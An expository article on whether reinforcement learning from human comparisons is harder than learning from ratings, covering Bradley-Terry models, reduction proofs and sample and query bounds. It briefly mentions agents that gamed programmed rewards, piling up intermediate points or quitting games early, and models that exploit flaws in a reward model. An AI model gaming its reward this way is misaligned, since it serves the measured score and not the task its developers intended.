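# Is learning from human preferences harder than learning from reward ratings?

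## Ratings, comparisons and four meanings of "harder"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that measures how good the agent's behaviour was. In a board game, it is easy to define as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. For many other tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so a person has to judge the behaviour. The person can rate one behaviour on an absolute scale or compare two behaviours and choose the better one. Researchers also call ratings cardinal feedback, and they call comparisons preferences or ordinal feedback.

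Engineers have built systems that learn from ratings and systems that learn from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts TAMER among the first methods close to today's. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions and a model learned to predict the scores. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from comparisons to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. It became prominent in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games by having people choose between clips of play, and ChatGPT later made it famous. Yet many researchers start from the view that comparisons must make learning harder, because you can work out which of two scores is higher but can't recover the scores from knowing which is higher.

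Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, and the chatbot writes an answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the question is the state and the whole answer is the action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here it is the language model itself, which gives each possible answer some probability. If the conversation goes on for ten turns, the sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. In most chatbot training, however, the episode ends after one turn, once the chatbot has answered the question and received a reward. This kind of one-step problem is called a contextual bandit.

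*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this set-up. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who gave both kinds of judgement. They ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt to produce training data, and scored the overall quality of single answers from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models. A labeler might give one explanation of why the sky is blue a 6, or rank it above another explanation without giving either a number.

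Theorists assume that a true reward underlies both kinds of judgement. This number measures how good an answer is, and the learner tries to maximise it but may never observe it. They evaluate a learned policy by its suboptimality, which is how far its expected true reward falls below that of the best policy. If the best policy would earn 6 on average and the learned one earns 5.5, the suboptimality is 0.5.

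### Fitting a reward model to each kind of judgement

People do not always pick the better answer, so the theory of comparisons needs a rule that connects true rewards to choices. The usual rule is that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards. The function that turns the gap into a probability is the link function. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the link function is the logistic curve:

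$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the true rewards, and $A \succ B$ means that the rater prefers A. Suppose the first explanation of the blue sky has a true reward of 5 and the second a true reward of 4. The gap is 1, so the probability that a rater prefers the first is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The probability would be 0.5 if the rewards were equal and about 0.95 if the gap were 3. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers the first explanation, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. This unit of reward may not match one point on a labeler's 1-to-7 scale.

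Rewards of 105 and 104 would give the same probability of 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparison data can identify only differences in reward, never the level. This doesn't matter for picking the best answer to a question, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change which answer is best. OpenAI's team shifted its learned rewards so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero.

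Raters cannot judge every answer a chatbot might write, so developers use the judgements they have to train a reward model, a function that predicts the reward of new behaviour. They commonly build it by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number. Training on ratings differs from training on comparisons in the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise.

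The usual loss for ratings is the squared error. If the labeler gave a 6 and the model predicts 5, the penalty is 1; if the model predicts 3, the penalty is 9. When three labelers rate the same answer 4, 5 and 6, the prediction with the smallest total penalty is the mean rating, 5.

For comparisons, the training loss is the logistic loss, $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the model scores the first explanation 1 point higher than the second. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler also preferred the first and 1.31 if the labeler preferred the second. In the latter case, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences".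 Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that both ratings and comparisons have produced leading reward models. They trained models with squared error on five-point ratings and with logistic loss on comparisons of the same answers.

The comparison recipe relies on disagreement among raters to recover the size of a gap. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer the first explanation, the gap that fits best is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. If all 100 prefer it, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always lowers the penalty. As Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, a given pair of answers in real data usually gets only one comparison, so there is no frequency from which to estimate the gap. The reward model has to estimate it using other pairs that look similar, and it has to assume that the logistic curve is the right one.

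### The argument from lost information

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes the common view precise. If three quantities form a chain in which the third depends on the first only through the second, the third cannot contain more information about the first than the second does. Let the first be the true rewards of two answers, the second a pair of scores, and the third a comparison computed from the scores. Then the comparison cannot contain more information about the true rewards than the scores do, and no estimation method can do better with the comparison than the best method does with the scores.

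Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, describe this reasoning in order to attack it. On their rating form a person can enter any of about a hundred values, while a comparison supplies a single bit. The difference is smaller on the 1-to-7 scale but still large. One score can carry up to 2.8 bits and two scores up to 5.6, while a comparison without ties carries at most one. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, start from the same observation, that one can always reconstruct preferences from rewards, and then ask whether the lost information matters.

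The inequality shows that comparisons computed from scores are no better than the scores themselves, but it doesn't show how much worse they are, or whether they are worse at all for a given purpose. For example, a learner who only has to pick the better of two answers loses nothing if the scores are discarded and their order is kept.

The argument also assumes that people compare two answers by scoring each one first, which they do not normally do. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that converting scores to comparisons is a fair test only if both kinds of judgement "suffer from the same type of statistical fluctuation". Shah and colleagues found in experiments that people's scores and comparisons do not. On a coarse scale, a labeler may also give two answers a 3 each and still prefer one of them, and that preference cannot be recovered from the scores.

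Another argument for the common view concerns algorithms. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) call learning from preferences "much harder" than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the learner never observes the rewards and can recover them only up to an added constant. They consider problems with many steps. Standard methods such as Q-learning estimate the total reward that will follow each action, and update that estimate by adding the reward just received to the estimate for the next state. A learner that sees only comparisons receives no reward to add. It also can't form an unbiased estimate of the total, since adding any constant to the rewards would produce the same preferences. Xu and colleagues conclude that Q-learning and its relatives generally do not apply.

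### True reward, programmed reward and human rating

Both arguments set comparisons against "rewards" or "scores", and those words cover three different things.

The theory assumes a true reward. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) say in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* that there is no objective scale for evaluating a chatbot's reply. They still assume that a true reward exists and that people want the policy that maximises it. Without some such assumption, "the best policy" would have no meaning in their theorems.

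A programmed reward is a number that software computes, such as points in a video game, the distance a simulated robot has walked, or a check that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It costs almost nothing, and a fixed rule gives the same number every time for the same behaviour. But it can differ from the true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In simulations, researchers often treat the programmed reward as the true one, so they can generate artificial comparisons from it and measure exactly how well the learner did.

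A human rating is what a labeler writes on the form. Ji and colleagues start from a standard model of it:

$$\text{rating} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is random error, such as the difference between the scores a labeler gives the same answer on a Monday and on a Friday, and it averages out over many ratings. Bias is systematic error, and it does not average out. Suppose labelers give long answers one point too many. A long explanation of why the sky is blue, with a true reward of 5, will then get an average rating near 6, and collecting more ratings will only bring the average closer to 6. Comparisons remove some biases but not others. If a labeler rates everything a point too high, the extra point cancels when the same labeler compares two answers. A bias toward long answers does not cancel when one answer is long and the other is short.

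*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models, received ratings across the entire scale. The spread may reflect different tastes, different uses of the scale, or raters with no real opinion about a routine greeting. Whatever the cause, one such rating is a poor stand-in for the true reward. Rating scales have another defect even when raters use them consistently. Whitfill and Slocum, who favour numerical feedback over comparisons, concede that an answer rated one out of five is not in any meaningful sense five times worse than an answer rated five.

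Most proofs in the literature measure comparisons against the true reward. In Wang, Liu and Jin's paper, the standard learner receives true rewards, at worst with small errors, and learning from scalar ratings is outside the paper's scope. The data processing argument is sound in that setting, because the model generates each comparison from the true rewards and some added randomness, so the comparison cannot contain information the rewards lack. But a company that trains a chatbot has no access to true rewards. It can ask its labelers for a number from 1 to 7 or for a choice between two answers, and both include the labelers' errors. A proof that comparisons are worse than the true reward, or nearly as good, therefore does not settle whether the company should collect ratings or comparisons.

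### What "harder" can mean

The word "harder" is just as ambiguous. Researchers use it for at least four different problems, and a method can have one without the others.

The most serious meaning of "harder" is that comparisons might not identify the best policy at all. Unlike the other difficulties, this one can't be overcome by collecting more data. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one policy earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another earns 0.01 every time. The risky policy is worth ten times as much on average, but a rater who compares one run of each without error will prefer the safe policy nine times out of ten. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine when raters are infallible in this way, and also when the learner does not know the link function. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar criticism of chatbot training,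 where correcting a dangerous medical error and polishing a sentence each count as one win in the data.

Learning may instead take more interactions with the environment. A method's sample complexity is the number of interactions it needs to find a good policy. This number can determine whether a project is feasible if the interactions wear out a robot's joints or require a slow simulator. It matters less for the one-turn chatbot, because an interaction is only a prompt and a new answer.

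Query complexity is the number of human judgements the learner needs from raters. Xu and colleagues count it separately from environment steps because judgements often cost more. Raters could compare every trajectory the learner generates. Wang, Liu and Jin note that this would require no extra samples, but the raters' workload would grow with the number of samples and might become too expensive.

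Even a count of judgements is a rough measure of human effort. When an OpenAI labeler ranked nine answers, that one ranking produced 36 comparisons. These were far from independent, and when the team shuffled such comparisons into one dataset as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Kaufmann and colleagues also judge that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, though each conveys relatively little information. A project that needs more comparisons than ratings might therefore still need fewer hours of work.

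Finally, comparisons may call for new algorithms. Xu and colleagues make this complaint about Q-learning, and it is a difficulty for researchers more than for raters or robots. Their results show that it can be largely separate from the other difficulties. They assume that the more valuable of two policies wins comparisons more often, by a margin that grows with the difference in value, and that the preferences meet a consistency condition. They also give the learner a simulator that can start from any state. Their new algorithm then finds a near-optimal policy in a number of steps of the same order as the known rate for ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator. So "much harder" in their paper means that the old methods do not carry over, not that the learner needs far more experience in this setting. Wang, Liu and Jin later disputed even this, proving that existing reward-based algorithms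 are enough for a wide range of preference models.

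## Proofs that preference learning reduces to reward learning

Wang, Liu and Jin argue by reduction, which means that they solve a new problem by converting it into an old one. They take a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs a reward after every action, and add software called the Preference-to-Reward interface, or P2R, that turns raters' comparisons into approximate rewards. If these rewards are accurate enough, the guarantees already proved for the algorithm carry over, so no new algorithm is needed.

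Suppose a robot learns to tidy a kitchen in runs of 10 steps. At each step it is in some state, such as standing at the sink with a dirty pan, and takes an action, such as scrubbing the pan. The interface works whether a rater compares two whole runs or two single steps, such as scrubbing the pan and putting a wet plate in the cupboard.

### How the interface turns comparisons into rewards

The interface starts with a set of plausible reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of state and action. The designer chooses the set and has to make it large enough to include the true reward function. It might contain every function with values between 0 and 1, or only weighted sums of a few known features, such as cleanliness and breakage.

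The robot then acts at random for one run, which the interface stores as a fixed reference trajectory. If raters compare single steps, the reference is one step instead. Wang, Liu and Jin require the reference to be something the robot actually did, because people may find it hard to judge artificial examples such as random pixels.

After that the learning algorithm trains as usual. Whenever it needs a reward for a step, the interface first checks whether it has already labelled that step. If not, it computes the gap between the step's reward and the reference's reward under every remaining candidate. If the tolerance is 0.01 and all the gaps are between 0.396 and 0.404, for example, the interface returns any one of them without asking the raters. If one candidate gives a gap of 0.1 and another gives 0.6, the interface sends the step to the raters.

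The raters compare the step with the reference many times, and the interface computes the share of comparisons that the step wins. It then inverts the link function to find the reward gap that would produce this share. If scrubbing the pan wins 599 of 1,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of $\ln(599/401)$, or 0.40. The learning algorithm receives 0.40 as its reward.

Finally, the interface adds the new measurement to its record and deletes from the set every candidate whose squared errors on the record add up to more than a fixed limit. A single measurement can settle the rewards of many other steps. For example, if the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the raters' opinion of scrubbing a pan also narrows down the reward for scrubbing a pot.

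Each reward the algorithm receives is the true reward minus a constant, the reward of the reference. This doesn't change which policy is best, because all runs have the same length and so every policy loses the same total. If the robot could end a run early, the subtraction might change which policy is best.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang, Liu and Jin assume that the link function is known to the designer and has a slope of at least some positive number $\alpha$ at every reward gap that can occur. They also assume that the true reward function is in the candidate set and that the learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards. The algorithm must find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one even if every reward is off by as much as $g(\epsilon)$.

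The slope matters because the interface infers a reward gap from a win rate. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 0.6 is about 0.015. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.24 there, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.06. Where the curve is ten times flatter, the same error in the win rate would give an error of 0.6 in the gap. The curve flattens quickly as reward gaps grow, so single steps, whose gaps are at most 1, are a favourable case.

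Now suppose the algorithm needs $C(\epsilon, \delta)$ samples to find such a policy from true rewards with probability at least $1-\delta$. Theorem 4 of the paper states that the same algorithm with the interface finds one from comparisons, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, using

$$C(\epsilon,\delta) \text{ samples} \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}\right) \text{ comparisons.}$$

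The $\tilde{O}$ means that the bound omits constant and logarithmic factors. $d$ is the eluder dimension of the candidate set, which measures how many behaviours the raters must judge before the rest become predictable. More exactly, it is the length of the longest sequence of behaviours in which, for each behaviour, some pair of candidates nearly agrees on all the earlier ones but disagrees on that one. If the rewards are entries in a table, $d$ is about the number of entries, because measuring one entry reveals nothing about the others. If the reward is a weighted sum of five features, $d$ is about five.

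The proof must show that the labels are accurate and that the interface rarely has to query the raters. Averaging over enough repetitions brings the win rate close to its true value, and the bound on the slope keeps the resulting error in the gap small. The true reward function therefore always fits the record well enough to stay in the set. When all the remaining candidates nearly agree on a step, any candidate's answer is nearly right because the true function is among them.

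The eluder dimension then limits how often the interface has to consult the raters. It sends them a step only if two candidates that fit all the earlier measurements disagree about that step, which can happen at most about $d$ times. Each time, the raters make about $d/(\alpha^2 g(\epsilon)^2)$ comparisons. Multiplying the number of consultations by the comparisons in each gives the bound in the theorem.

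The tolerance assumption is easy to meet in small problems. Wang, Liu and Jin show that any algorithm for problems with a finite table of states and actions can tolerate errors of about $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps. Running the algorithm at a target of $\epsilon/2$ is enough, and this increases the number of samples by only a constant factor. They also give a method that makes any algorithm tolerant, but only to errors of $1/C(\epsilon,\delta)$. With such a small tolerance, the bound on comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples.

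### Five million episodes and 650 million judgements

To see what the theorem promises in practice, give the kitchen robot 10 states, 5 actions and runs of 10 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The aim is a policy whose expected total reward is within 0.1 of the best. Wang, Liu and Jin combine their interface with UCBVI-BF, an existing algorithm for tabular problems. With $H$ for the number of steps, $S$ for states and $A$ for actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds come to

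$$\text{episodes} \approx \frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{10^3 \cdot 10 \cdot 5}{0.1^2} = 5 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{comparisons} \approx \frac{H^2 S^2 A^2}{\alpha^2 \epsilon^2} = \frac{10^2 \cdot 10^2 \cdot 5^2}{0.197^2 \cdot 0.1^2} \approx 650 \text{ million}$$

An episode is one run of the robot, and 0.197 is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of 1. UCBVI-BF has the same bound of 5 million episodes when it receives the true rewards. The bound for learning from preferences also includes 650 million comparisons, or about 13 million comparisons with the reference for each of the 50 combinations of state and action.

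The second figure is an upper bound, and a loose one for a table. The general proof requires each label to be more precise because the interface fits every candidate to all the labels at once, so their errors can add up. In a table, each label concerns only its own entry. Measuring each of the 50 rewards separately to within 0.01 would take roughly $1/(0.197^2 \cdot 0.01^2)$, or 260,000 comparisons per entry and 13 million in total. At ten seconds per comparison, one person working full time would need 18 years to make 13 million comparisons and 900 years to make 650 million.

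When Wang, Liu and Jin write that their approach "incurs no sample complexity overhead", they are counting interactions with the environment, not human judgements. Five million runs may take little time in a fast simulator, but the learner also needs human judgements, which it would not need if the reward were programmed.

The theorem's bound on the number of judgements depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how complicated the world is. Suppose the kitchen has 10,000 states instead of 10, but the reward is a weighted sum of five known features. The bound on episodes rises to 5 billion. The bound on comparisons is about 6.5 million, and adding more states would not change it. If the raters had to judge every step the robot took, they would have to judge 50 billion steps.

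Chatbot developers usually train the whole reward model first instead, and start reinforcement learning afterwards. Wang, Liu and Jin object that this requires a good dataset. Without one, finding the behaviours worth judging is at least as hard as the reinforcement learning problem itself. With the interface, the learning algorithm does this search, and raters judge only behaviours it has reached.

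Rankings can, in theory, reduce the number of queries further. If a rater can rank $K$ behaviours at once, the interface could put $K/2$ copies of the new step and $K/2$ copies of the reference into one list. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, the list yields $K/2$ independent comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin doubt their own result here because a real person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently.

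### P-OMLE and the query bound

The interface needs many comparisons because it measures a reward precisely before the algorithm can use it. Wang, Liu and Jin also modify one algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), so that it can learn directly from single comparisons. They call the modified version P-OMLE.

P-OMLE keeps a set of possible worlds, each combining a candidate reward function with a candidate model of how the environment responds to actions. In every round, it picks the world and policy with the highest predicted reward relative to a reference trajectory. It runs the policy, and a rater compares the resulting trajectory with the reference once. If the predicted reward was too high, the new data tend to show this. P-OMLE then discards the worlds under which the observed judgements and environment responses are much less likely than under the best-fitting world.

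A single comparison is too noisy to give a usable reward, but it still changes the likelihoods, so P-OMLE doesn't need to measure the same trajectory repeatedly. Wang, Liu and Jin's bound on the number of comparisons grows with the cube of $d$ when they connect ordinary OMLE to the interface, but only linearly with $d$ for P-OMLE.

However, P-OMLE needs a comparison in every round, so its bound on comparisons also includes the difficulty of learning how the environment works, which the interface's bound does not. P-OMLE's bound contains two further factors, the square of the number of steps and the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For runs of 10 steps and a table of rewards recorded to two decimals, ignoring constants, the part of P-OMLE's bound that concerns the reward is lower than the interface's bound only when the table has more than about 460 entries.

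### Preferences that fit no reward

Everything so far assumes that a true reward lies behind the comparisons. Some patterns of preference rule this out. Suppose a chatbot can answer in a concise, a detailed or a witty style, and users' choices follow the pattern of rock-paper-scissors. Each row gives the share of comparisons that a style wins:

| | Against concise | Against detailed | Against witty |
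|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Detailed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Witty | 70% | 30% | 50% |

If each style had a reward and the style with the higher reward won more often, concise would need a higher reward than detailed, detailed a higher one than witty, and witty a higher one than concise, which is impossible. Psychologists have found such cycles in experiments, and Wang, Liu and Jin cite 1969 work by Amos Tversky.

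Without a reward to maximise, we need another definition of the best policy. Wang, Liu and Jin use the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. No single style in the table qualifies, since each loses to another 70% of the time. A chatbot that picks one of the three styles at random, with equal probability, is a von Neumann winner. It wins $(50 + 30 + 70)/3 = 50\%$ of the time against concise answers, and the same against the other two styles.

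The mixture need not be even. Let concise beat detailed 90% of the time, detailed beat witty 70% and witty beat concise 60%. The von Neumann winner is then witty four times in seven, concise twice and detailed once. In mathematical terms, it is the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\, \tau' \sim \pi'}\big[M(\tau, \tau')\big]$$

where $M(\tau,\tau')$ is the probability that a rater prefers trajectory $\tau$ to trajectory $\tau'$. Such a policy always exists. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, had already examined the same idea under the name of maximal lotteries.

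Wang, Liu and Jin base their second reduction on the two-player game that the formula describes. Each player acts in a separate copy of the environment and can't see or affect the other's copy. At the end, a rater compares the two trajectories, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching. Any equilibrium policy of this game is a von Neumann winner of the original problem, so algorithms that find equilibria from rewards can also learn from arbitrary preferences.

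The game is easier to solve if raters look only at the final state, such as how a kitchen looks after tidying. Each player can then run a single-player algorithm without any knowledge of the game, as long as the algorithm is designed for adversarial problems. In these problems, rewards can change arbitrarily from run to run. Here the reward for the same kitchen can change because the opponent keeps learning.

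With the 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps from before, the bound for this method is about 50 million runs with one comparison each, again ignoring constants. The resulting policy would lose to any other policy at most 55% of the time. For problems that are too large for a table but have a linear structure, Wang, Liu and Jin derive a bound that grows with the fourteenth power of the number of steps, which proves that a solution exists but offers little practical guidance.

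For preferences that depend on the whole trajectory, they adapt OMLE to the game. They leave open whether the general problem reduces to ordinary single-player reinforcement learning, as it does when a true reward exists.

The von Neumann winner can also differ from the best policy when a true reward exists, but only if the environment is random. In Xu and colleagues' example of a safe and a risky policy, the safe one wins most comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner, although the risky one has the higher average reward. The second reduction therefore solves a different problem from the first and does not show that comparisons are enough to maximise reward.

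### From dueling bandits to trajectories

The idea of converting comparisons into rewards predates the interface and comes from research on bandits, which are problems with repeated choices among a fixed set of options. In an ordinary bandit, the learner picks one option and receives a reward, while in a dueling bandit it picks two and finds out only which one won. Wang, Liu and Jin credit Ailon, Karnin and Joachims with a 2014 reduction from dueling bandits to ordinary ones. Wang, Liu and Jin's own reduction covers problems with many steps, where actions also determine which situations the learner faces next.

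Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) had already studied such problems with specialised algorithms in *Dueling RL*. They measure success by regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over all rounds. In each round the learner runs two policies, a rater compares their trajectories, and the regret grows by the average shortfall of the two policies. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of known features of the whole trajectory, so it need not split into rewards for single steps.

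Pacchiano and colleagues analyze an algorithm that keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats on the evidence so far, then runs the two whose features differ in the direction it is least certain about. They prove that its regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, whether or not the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to actions. This is also the usual rate for learning from rewards, and it means that halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds.

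However, a learner that needs a rater in every round is slow, and it uses human judgements even while it is only learning how the environment works. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) separates exploration from collecting feedback. The learner first explores without feedback and collects pairs of trajectories that differ in informative ways. Raters then judge all the pairs, and the learner fits a reward and computes a policy.

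In the tabular setting of Pacchiano and colleagues, this method needs the same order of trajectories as before, but the number of human judgements depends on the number of reward features rather than the number of states or actions. Zhan and colleagues approach the problem differently from Wang, Liu and Jin but also conclude that the learner needs human raters only to learn the reward.

Later work has kept the reduction and tried to make it more efficient. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents general methods, with proofs, that call a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as a subroutine. One version selects the most informative pairs for raters to compare and updates its estimates only occasionally, so that many raters can work in parallel. In experiments, it performed about as well as learning from rewards and needed far fewer queries than the basic version.

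The results are less encouraging for some harder problems. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) study environments with continuous states, where rewards and movements follow smooth curves that need not be linear. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard model of problems with many steps, and a kernel specifies how smooth the curves are. The learner gets one comparison per round and never sees a reward. Pavlovic and colleagues prove that its average shortfall still goes to zero. This is the first such result for the whole Matérn family of kernels.

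Pavlovic and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall can go to zero very slowly, at a rate that depends on a parameter $\beta$, which is larger for smoother curves. At $\beta = 2$, the bound shrinks with the twelfth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. For very smooth curves, that factor approaches the usual four. They do not know whether a better algorithm could improve on these rates.

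They also call preference feedback "substantially more challenging" than a reward after every action. This need not contradict Wang, Liu and Jin, because the comparison changes two things at once. Preferences omit the size of the reward and, because one judgement covers a whole run, they also omit its timing. A single score for each run would omit the timing too.

Much of the difficulty in their proof comes from the timing of the feedback. The best methods for rewards after every action divide the space of states into regions and learn about each region separately, which is impossible when a judgement covers a path through many regions. The learner also cannot compute the usual bonus for exploring uncertain paths, because it does not know in advance which path a run will take, so Pavlovic and colleagues add random noise to the estimated rewards instead. One advantage of their algorithm is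 that its running time grows polynomially with the number of rounds, which nobody has shown for the only reward-based method with a comparable guarantee.

### Matching rates under KL regularisation

Chatbot training differs from all of these problems in a way that helps the learner. Developers do not want the highest reward at any price, because a model that drifts far from its starting point may exploit flaws in the reward model. They subtract a penalty for drifting:

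$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R(x,a)$ is the reward of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty for moving away. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by $e^{\eta R(x,a)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the rescaled probabilities, so the learner doesn't need to know this constant, which is the only thing about the rewards that comparisons can't reveal.

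Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem with both ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Without the penalty, the number of samples needed to reach error $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so a tenfold smaller error takes a hundred times as much data. With the penalty and a small enough $\epsilon$, it grows as $1/\epsilon$, so a tenfold smaller error takes only ten times as much data. They prove the $1/\epsilon$ rate for both kinds of feedback, using an algorithm that collects one batch of judgements on the reference model's answers and another on the answers of a partly trained model. They also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case, and the lower bound is the same for ratings and comparisons.

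Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) find in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the learner does not need to explore deliberately. It can fit a model to the comparisons it has, adopt the best policy under that model, and repeat. Without a penalty, the learner could settle on a poor answer and never try a better one. With the penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy keeps each answer's probability within a factor of $e^{\eta}$ of its probability under the reference model. At $\eta = 1$ that factor is about 2.7, so every answer the reference model might give keeps a reasonable chance of appearing.

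Wu and colleagues show that regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Between a thousand and a million rounds, a logarithm doubles, while a square root grows about 32-fold. The result matches earlier bounds for learners that observe rewards directly. It also extends to preferences that no reward function can represent, if a penalised version of the two-player game replaces the reward objective.

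Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) make the most direct comparison in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. They analyse greedy learning from rewards and from comparisons, and derive the same formula for both. Their bounds no longer depend on the eluder dimension, which can be very large for flexible models such as neural networks. The table compares their result with those of Zhao and colleagues. $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $T$ is the number of rounds and $B$ is the largest possible reward. The sample bounds hold for small $\epsilon$.

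| Result | Rewards or ratings | Bradley-Terry comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case (Zhao and colleagues) | $\eta \log N / \epsilon$ | $\eta \log N / \epsilon$ |
| Samples that are enough (Zhao and colleagues) | $B^2\, \eta \log N / \epsilon$ | $e^{B}\, \eta \log N / \epsilon$ |
| Regret of greedy learning (Wang, Hong and Wang) | $\eta e^{2\eta} \log T \log (NT)$ | $\eta e^{2\eta} \log T \log (NT)$ |

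The second row is the exception. The factor $e^B$ arises because the logistic curve flattens, and *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) has since shown that a different algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth. The factor does not appear in the third row because Wang, Hong and Wang restrict rewards to between 0 and 1.

All these bounds leave out constants, which can be large, so two problems with the same formula may not be equally hard. Wu and colleagues state a simple bound for general preferences, but when Wang, Hong and Wang traced the full version through the proof, they found a factor of $e^{9\eta}$, which is about 8,100 at $\eta = 1$. Their own analysis reduces this factor to $e^{\eta}$, or about 2.7. They have not tested in practice whether learning from comparisons matches learning from rewards. The one experiment in their paper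 uses only rewards and compares greedy learning with deliberate exploration.

The ratings in these theorems are also less flawed than real ones. Zhao and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, in which people score answers for helpfulness and other qualities. They model each score as the true reward plus random noise, and Wang, Hong and Wang likewise assume that the observed rewards are correct on average. Neither model includes bias, such as a labeler's liking for long answers. The theorems show that comparisons can match the rate of noisy but unbiased ratings, which labelers may not be able to supply.

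## The cost of comparisons when one option is far better

Several of the results that find learning from comparisons about as easy as learning from ratings assume rewards between 0 and 1. Within that range, even an answer with the highest possible reward beats one with the lowest only 73% of the time. Real answers can differ much more than this. For example, a correct solution to an arithmetic problem should beat a wrong one almost every time, and a learner gains little from a comparison whose result it could have predicted.

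Suppose a chatbot has written two good explanations of why the sky is blue, A and B, and A's true reward is 0.5 higher. A rater compares each only with a weak explanation, C. If B's reward is 5 higher than C's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that B wins 99.3% of its comparisons and A wins 99.6%. The learner can tell A from B only by their rare losses, about four per thousand for A and seven for B. If B's reward is 10 higher than C's, A loses only about three comparisons per hundred thousand and B about five.

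The slope of the logistic curve captures this effect, because it gives the change in the win rate per unit of reward. If the better answer wins with probability $p$, the slope is $p(1-p)$. A single comparison also has variance $p(1-p)$, so after $n$ comparisons the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The table applies this formula. Its last column gives the number of comparisons needed to reduce the standard error to 0.5, which is the difference between A and B.

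| Reward gap to C | Chance of beating C | Slope | Comparisons needed per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

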